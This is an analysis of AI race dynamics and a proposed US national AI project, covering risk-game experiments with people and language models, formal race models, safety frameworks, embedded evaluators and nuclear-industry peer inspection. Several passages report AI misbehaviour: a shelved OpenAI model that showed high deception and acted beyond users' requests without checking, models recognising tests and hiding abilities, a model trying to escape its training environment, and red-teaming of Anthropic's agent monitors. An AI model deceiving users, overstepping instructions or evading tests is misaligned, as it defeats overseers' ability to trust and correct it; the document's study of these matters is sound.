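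The other player's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 70% of the time. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. The researchers allowed for this in a second regression. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were then only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and this increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

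### Does falling behind matter more than risk?

The paper's title attributes unsafe choices to falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the simpler regressions, which average across all these situations, position made no clear difference.

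Some of the confusion arises because the game's Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who like playing Unsafe. To separate the effect of being ahead from that preference, an experimenter would have to assign players to positions at random.

The level of risk doesn't have a clear effect either. In the round-by-round regressions, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% or 90% reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by an eighth to a sixth, which could easily be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't establish that falling behind matters more than risk. It better supports the idea that people copy their rivals, although the researchers looked for this only after their original predictions had failed.

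If real developers behave the same way, visible restraint and visible recklessness could both spread. The conduct of AI companies is better evidence of that than a game played for small sums. The game also left out the hazard externality, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. It always had two players, so we can't tell from it whether adding a third would make people less careful.

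### Language models in larger races

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the people's choices with those of seven language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. A model that chose Unsafe as often as people did on average could still respond quite differently to its rival.

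These choices may have involved little strategy. Another model the researchers tested, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model to be very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that used AI agents to plan its strategy might therefore get advice that depended more on how it had described itself than on the state of the race.

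Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even the small differences may have nothing to do with competition. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of players and keep the prize and the risk the same.

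## Does centralising at home calm or sharpen the race between states?

Merging the American developers would end the race among them but not the race with China. Aschenbrenner wants a merger partly because he thinks a pooled project would get far enough ahead to slow down when it needed to. Others expect Beijing to see the project as a bid for dominance and respond in kind. Nobody has observed either outcome, so the arguments rest on formal models, comparisons with older arms races, and how quickly rivals have copied each other's AI so far.

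### Two predictions about the lead

A pooled project would have more compute than any one company, and it might also leak less. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how fast American advances have spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. A secret project without public customers would prevent both kinds of leak, though it would still have to keep out spies.

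Arbel and Tokson draw the opposite lesson, that a lead isn't worth racing for because it won't last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the same argument and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and it comes from a period when American companies were selling access to their best models, so it is weak evidence of how long a secret project could stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they think AI know-how spreads much more easily.

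The second prediction starts from the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Beijing would struggle to see a secret American merger, ordered in the name of beating China, as defensive. It might pool its own compute, try to steal the weights or sabotage the project. A pause would also be harder to justify at home, because the project's managers would have to tell Congress they were giving up the lead it had funded.

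How much a merger would provoke China depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it probably isn't, judging by its public statements and actions. They see none of the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. But if they are right, an American national project intended to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

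### How China's response changes the lead

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. Merging the five largest would multiply the leader's compute by about 3.5, which is equivalent to a little under five months of progress once better algorithms are counted. China could respond by pooling its own compute, and the table shows its gain in months, calculated the same way.

| Increase in compute for China's leading developer | China's gain | American lead | Lead left after a six-month American pause |
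|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 13.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 2 times | 2.6 months | 11.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 3.5 times | 4.7 months | 9.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 6 times | 6.7 months | 7.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 10 times | 8.6 months | 5.1 months | None; China is ahead |

The lead over China grows if China responds weakly, stays the same if China gets an equal boost from pooling its own compute, and shrinks if China gets a bigger one. China could get a bigger boost because its chips are so scattered, although many of them are old or unreliable. Theft could matter more than anything in the table. If China stole the model weights, the lead would shrink to the time China needed to get the copy running.

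The table treats pooling as a single jump. If pooling instead made both countries work 25% faster from then on, the American lead would shrink from nine months to 7.2, because China would need less time to cover the same amount of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that going faster would also give safety researchers less time to work with each generation of models before the next one replaced it.

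### When both sides stop

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down, which is much easier if its rival would also stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when this happens in *Racing to Ruin*. Their model is of two companies, but they note that it may also apply to the United States and China.

Each rival advances its technology at the same speed until it stops for good. Its benefits grow with its own technology and fall as the other's improves. The more advanced of the two technologies creates a risk of a disaster that would end the benefits for both. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep what they have built.

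If each side sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which the risk from continuing outweighs the extra benefit even for a side whose rival has just stopped. A state that stops at that point knows that the other will notice and want to stop too. Rivalry still makes them go further than they otherwise might. With one set of the economists' illustrative numbers, a developer whose rival had never started would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two active rivals could continue until 3.5.

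Slow detection can undo this. A state that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and the rival's progress keeps the danger alive in the meantime. In a simple version of the model, both sides can end up racing until disaster strikes if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α).

Here λ is the rate of disaster, α is the growth in benefits from a state's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future. Fudenberg and Koh use λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the chance of disaster in the first year of racing is 63%, and the delay would have to exceed 15 years. So if each side is sure that the other is rational, even quite poor monitoring is enough. Even with longer delays, racing isn't certain, because stopping together is also stable.

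Trust matters more. Suppose each state suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. One could stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both could stop on an agreed date. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first. But it also makes it more tempting to carry on past the agreed date until the other side is confirmed to have stopped, and if both do that, neither stops.

With the same numbers, suppose each side thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years, they can stop together, though they may also race. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, but even with instant detection the model allows up to a 30% chance that two willing sides race forever.

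An 8% chance is enough for cooperation here only because the assumed danger is so extreme. By the model's formulas, faster detection makes a deal harder when each side sees between about a 7% and 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the risk of disaster were 45% a year instead of 63%, that range would be about 34% to 42%, which seems closer to how two wary governments might see each other. A modest improvement in monitoring could then make a deal harder, and a much bigger one might be needed to undo that effect.

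Real governments can restart a programme after stopping it. Fudenberg and Koh say their limit on how far rivals race would then no longer hold, although the threat of restarting could also lead both to stop earlier. They also consider that if the danger persists after development ends, states already living with a high risk would have less to lose and might race for longer.

### How long a model can stay hidden

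Fudenberg and Koh's other model lets rivals change speed at any time, which fits states better. It can be used to calculate how much secrecy there can be before mutual restraint breaks down. Suppose a country's own progress raises its benefits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 15%. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of AI development, and that both countries discount the future at 10% a year.

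In this version of the model, if developing AI faster than safety work can keep up carries a 5% yearly risk of disaster, two countries can keep holding back as long as new systems stay hidden for less than about 4.7 years. With a 3% risk, the limit is about eleven months. Below 2.5%, both countries race even if they can see each other's systems immediately, and above 10% they can keep holding back however long systems stay hidden. Companies usually release systems within months because they need customers, whereas a secret national project could work for years without showing anyone its best system. Such a project would therefore do most to undermine restraint when the risk is moderate. The calculation leaves out the danger that a hidden system causes harm before its developer deploys it.

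The same model also suggests that a comfortable lead is less secure than it sounds. In the cooperative outcome, the side that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. An American project that paused should therefore expect China to use the time to close the gap. If the leader is already far beyond what is safe, it may prefer never to wait.

### Deploying first despite the danger

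Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It works as intended with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. If it works, the second state still gets a share *S* of its value. The payoffs are

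first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The harm from a disaster is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deployment is worth its risks only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

If *I* = 1, π = 80%, *D* = 20 and *S* = 0, a state would rather go first when the AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the expected payoff from deploying it is negative unless it is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If the disaster were five times as bad, the upper limit would rise to 26.25 and the lower limit would stay at 1.25.

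Distrust makes the problem worse. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it can believe that deploying first protects the world. In the example, this reduction in risk is worth 2, twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy its AGI even if it had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". The leaders of a national project would feel it strongly if they believed that only America could build AGI safely.

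The size of the disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, the size would matter, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states can cooperate if the expected harm is large enough. Tan says that model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. If so, a merger that convinced Beijing that the race had begun could do harm even if it lengthened the American lead.

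Tan's remedy is to make second place worth more. In the example, guaranteeing the second state about 44% of the prize would keep either state from deploying until the benefits to both outweighed the combined risk. A government that had just created a project to win the race would have trouble offering the loser nearly half the prize.

### What a rival can see

A very large data centre is hard to hide, whether the state or a private company controls it. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite photographs alone. But their highest estimate was about four times their lowest, and photographs can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

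Companies reveal much more about their work than satellite pictures of their buildings show, because they sell their models, report their spending to investors and lose staff to competitors. A secret project would stop most of this, leaving China to rely on satellite pictures and espionage. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is already much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same situation and each believe it would win a war. Less public information would make such mistakes more likely.

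A promise to stop training might be easier to check if it came from a single project rather than several companies. Companies that stopped training would still serve customers, so their data centres would look much the same from above, while a project without customers could switch off whole buildings. Washington would also have only one developer to make comply with an agreement.

Satellite images couldn't prove that all frontier work had ended, though. About 15,000 H100s would be enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a government could hide them in an ordinary commercial data centre. Checking a promise to stop would require inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips, and the managers of a secret project would probably be very reluctant to allow either.

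Tan expects better monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a state that knows its rival is years away from AGI can take its time. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system of its own. A pooled project preparing one enormous training run could prompt that kind of rush. Several companies releasing slightly better models every few months might not, unless one of them suddenly pulled ahead.

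### Sabotage and war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop the race through "mutually assured AI malfunction". States would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any such project, preferably with cyberattacks or covert sabotage and with missiles only as a last resort.

A pooled project would be an obvious target, though perhaps a well-defended one. Strong defences against hackers are one of the best reasons for a national project, but they would also weaken milder threats, such as cyberattacks, as deterrents. If rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war.

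Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack to prevent a rival from getting superintelligence. Politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, a cyberattack might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible cause of war.

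### Is the race worth winning?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They compare the usual view of the race with their own by scoring each outcome.

| Outcome for one country | Usual view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
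| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a race between the two countries because it would increase several dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control. They lower the score for one country racing alone because a small lead may not bring military dominance, and rivals can use theft or sabotage to prevent a large one.

With their own scores, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy therefore depends on another claim they make, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If American racing made Chinese racing certain, the United States would do better to hold back if that reduced the chance of China racing to below two-thirds, or below one-third with the usual scores. These thresholds are only illustrative, since they say that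 only the order of the scores matters, but the thresholds show how much depends on China's response.

The main reply is that letting an authoritarian state win would be worse than the risks of racing. A government such as China's might use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently and end free elections everywhere. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument is serious if a lead in AI does bring lasting dominance, and it doesn't depend on American companies or officials being especially trustworthy.

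Several critics answer that the dangers of racing come from the same belief that winning would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues cite it on the risks of preventive war, weaker safety precautions and an American monopoly that could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead to work on safety, since it assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that the US government would care enough about safety to slow down. If the winner lost control of its AI, it would matter little which country had built it.

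The fear that an authoritarian state will win the race is a better argument for staying ahead than for pooling compute. American companies already lead, so merging them would help only if it extended their lead by more than China's response shortened it. A merger could also bring about part of what its supporters fear, because it would give the Chinese Communist Party a strong reason to put DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, which still compete with one another, under a single command.

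## How safety practice spreads between companies and inside one project

Developers race their rivals but also learn from them. When one finds a better way to test or control its models, the overall danger falls much further if the others copy it. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one discovers a method that cuts its own risk to 1%. If it keeps the method to itself, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is still 19%. If all five use it, that chance falls to 5%. A single national project using the same method would have a 1% risk without depending on other companies to adopt it.

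This is a good argument for a merger if the project would have found the method in the first place. Companies find some of their methods by watching each other, and a merger would change or end most of the ways they do this.

### How a method reaches a rival

Safety practice spreads most openly through publication. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly described a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and versions of it later became standard across the industry. A secret project would probably classify much of its research. Its staff could still read that research, but foreign developers couldn't, and a catastrophe caused by one of them would hurt the project's country too. The project could publish its safety work and keep the rest secret, but a paper on controlling a model often reveals something about how to build one.

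Staff who move between companies take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, joined them in 2024 after publicly complaining that OpenAI was neglecting safety. A merger would put these people in one organisation, where they could probably share what they knew faster. But a researcher who lost an argument there would have no other frontier developer to join in their own country.

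Outside evaluators also see the work of several companies. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has done similar work at OpenAI. It can't share one company's secrets with another, but its staff get better at knowing where to look for problems. Evaluators in a secret project would need security clearances and would have no second developer to compare it with.

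Customers spread some practices by refusing to buy models that leak their data or ignore instructions. A government that ran its own project would want reliable models too, but it couldn't switch to a competitor if it didn't get them.

Finally, safety practices spread when companies imitate each other. Ball expects the standards that leading firms adopt to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. Imitation is legally safer than direct cooperation, which can raise antitrust problems, because a company can copy what a rival has announced without talking to it. A single project would have no domestic rival to copy or be embarrassed by.

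### Frontier safety frameworks

The best-documented example of imitation is the frontier safety framework, a company's written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The response might be tighter security, more safeguards before release, or a halt.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, and xAI released a draft. The practice took about 17 months to spread from one company to most of the big American developers, with some help from the governments that sought the Seoul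 commitments.

METR maintains a catalogue of the elements the frameworks share, which it updated in December 2025. The companies copied the structure more readily than the difficult details. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, published in September 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse found that many of the danger thresholds were poorly defined. Only xAI had specified which tests it would use, and it hadn't decided at what scores it would act.

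The companies also test at different intervals, measured in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI tested after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 16-fold in a year, OpenAI would test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

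Some commitments have since weakened, and the weakening spread too. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. It reasoned that stopping by itself would do little good if less careful companies carried on.

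Each of these changes is defensible on its own, since keeping a dangerous model back prevents less harm if a rival has already released a similar one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all of them, much as the keenest developer does in Polborn's model. The changes are the clearest evidence of a race to the bottom in the companies' own documents, though they show only what the companies reserved the right to do. A company could weaken its written policy and still take more precautions than before.

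Companies have started to adopt some safety practices because the law requires them, rather than by copying each other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out how the company meets legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI still keeps its older, voluntary framework for practices that go beyond the law, which it can loosen whenever it likes, unlike its legal duties.

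A national project could have a single framework with no escape clause about domestic rivals, though it might well have one about China. If the framework were secret, outsiders wouldn't see changes to it. People noticed the companies' retreats because they could compare the old and new texts.

### The gap between the best and the worst

Companies with similar frameworks can behave very differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unsafe AI, has outside experts grade the leading companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. None of the eight got above a D for preventing existential catastrophe.

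Five months earlier, DeepSeek and Z.ai had both failed, while Anthropic's grade was the same. The worst companies seem to be slowly catching up, though the institute changed some of its measures between the two editions. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it doesn't follow, and a careful company that publishes little will look worse than it is. The grades are also a year old, so they don't cover the events of autumn 2026.

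Even so, after two years of published frameworks, a wide gap remained between the third-ranked company and the fourth. The gap matters because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. A merger under the best company's rules would close the gap within one country, but an American project would not include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and could do more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed what the company considered high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI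 Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

OpenAI had been tightening its rules for some weeks. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one of the large runs on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, OpenAI also began requiring models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its staff could use them.

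OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company in a close race can hold back a finished model, and that competition doesn't force companies to release whatever they build. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and it had been releasing models at what Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, calls "breakneck speed".

OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of a race to the top, which would require competition to have caused the restraint or spread it to others. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two leading companies as moving apart. OpenAI paused some of its work only days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's Amodei called for a general slowdown the following month, but he gave his own reasons, including the attack by OpenAI's agents.

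OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and does things they didn't ask for. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but made it much easier to build a biological weapon would be a harder test, because many customers would buy it. OpenAI also lost fairly little from the delay, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

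A secret project might have found the same faults and made the same decision. But it would have had no public release to cancel, so its main decision would have been whether to let its own researchers use the model. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model. Outsiders can't easily check that at a company, and checking would be harder still at a secret project, where they might know only that the project exists.

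### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside experts who work inside a company and can see things it doesn't publish. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a model only once it is finished is too late. A misaligned model could do harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before any final test.

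On 12 September 2026, Altman matched Amodei's promise to let such assessors in. By 15 October, a team from METR had started work at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table omits Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, because it will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It also omits METR's work at OpenAI, which concentrates on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

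| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
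| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even when an outside assessor is free to publish its conclusions, the public learns less if the company can redact the evidence. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the same competition that encouraged Anthropic to allow outside scrutiny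 also limited what the public could learn. In the exercise METR had run with four companies that spring, almost none of the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but worries that OpenAI is retreating. He notes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

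Some of OpenAI's terms are still useful. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI won't confirm something its staff told Apollo Research, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

This seems to be a real but limited race to the top. Anthropic made a demanding promise, its main rival publicly matched it almost immediately, and nine weeks later outsiders had agreements to work inside both companies. But the promise spread faster and more completely than the access did. We would expect this if companies compete for a reputation for safety, because public promises are easier to compare than contracts. Common standards would make weak imitations easier to spot, but Anthropic's *Partnering with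 Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still none for what assessors should see or how they should report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to decline the audit. But few people can assess a frontier model, and a national project would have to draw its inspectors from the same small group after hiring many of them as developers.

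### One rule everywhere, and one mistake

A national project wouldn't have to wait for safety practices to spread between companies. If one team invented a better alignment test in March, the director could require every team to use it in April. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage. The project could also set one list of thresholds for pausing, without worrying that the developer with the weakest safeguards would pull ahead.

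The same order would spread a bad test just as quickly. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or hide what they can do. If every team relied on one test and the models learned to recognise it, all the models could pass while remaining dangerous. Companies with different tests would be less likely to all miss the same problem. If each team had an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a widely used method, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five teams noticed it.

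A single project could get some of the benefit of having separate companies by keeping five teams with different methods. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will work. It would be hard to keep the teams independent when they share a director, budget and deadline.

### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a national project less dangerous if the US government creates one. She doesn't argue for or against creating it.

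| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report on models every quarter, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run, but longer stops need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal powers from Congress approve large training runs and internal uses of models |
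| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the probability of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts who don't build AI track China's progress and plan for crises |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work |

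She based the features partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she doesn't report how many people she interviewed or how far they agreed. The proposals are therefore informed suggestions. Nobody has tried them on a frontier project, although several borrow from practices with a track record elsewhere.

The pause protocol, for example, is based on a practice at Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. An AI engineer who thought a model was trying to escape its training environment would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would have to justify the stop within an hour or so, and if the threat seemed credible, the board would decide whether to continue. A foreign agent could use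 this power to sabotage the project, but the delay would be brief unless someone senior approved it.

The staff would also have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. They would have to do this before the first stage of training, before later training, before internal use, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. The board would judge only technical safety and would have no say in how the government used the AI against other countries. This limits the board's power but leaves the hardest political decisions to others.

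Dissenting staff could also raise concerns anonymously through a representative, which would partly replace the option of leaving for a rival. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has three-person panels review employees' technical objections, with members from outside the employee's chain of command where possible. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that agencies have sometimes punished dissenters even where their rules forbid it, so she also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

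The geopolitics division is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in the Manhattan Project, where several scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them take too many risks. Analysts who don't build the AI have less reason to overstate China's progress, but they would still work for a government that might want to hear exaggerated estimates.

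AI systems that do research would put the most strain on the arrangement. If they made development 30 times as fast, people might have to do 30 times as much checking to keep up, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speedup. Like Westover, she doubts that developers can yet make a sound safety case for much more advanced models. A board that followed its rules would therefore have to make the project wait until the science improved.

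A government's response to these features is therefore a useful test of what its national project is for. A government that wants safety could accept the delay, but one that wants to reach AGI first would be tempted to appoint a more agreeable board or ask Congress to weaken it. Competing companies could adopt most of the features too. OpenAI already has a simple checkpoint, a compulsory alignment test before internal use, though its own managers decide what counts as passing.

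### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Competing companies can also create a shared inspectorate without merging. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. Many of its members are engineers on loan from other operators, so they bring methods from their own plants and take new ones home. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the industry's best practice and gives it a grade. INPO keeps its reports confidential but shares the grades among the operators' chief executives, which puts peer pressure on those with low grades. The industry's mutual insurer also charges poorly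 graded plants higher premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. By his account, INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve it, without success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better after the government had shown that it could close the plant.

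A typical reactor went from several emergency shutdowns a year around 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the drop, but government regulation also became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to say how much. In 2002, however, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and government inspectors had missed.

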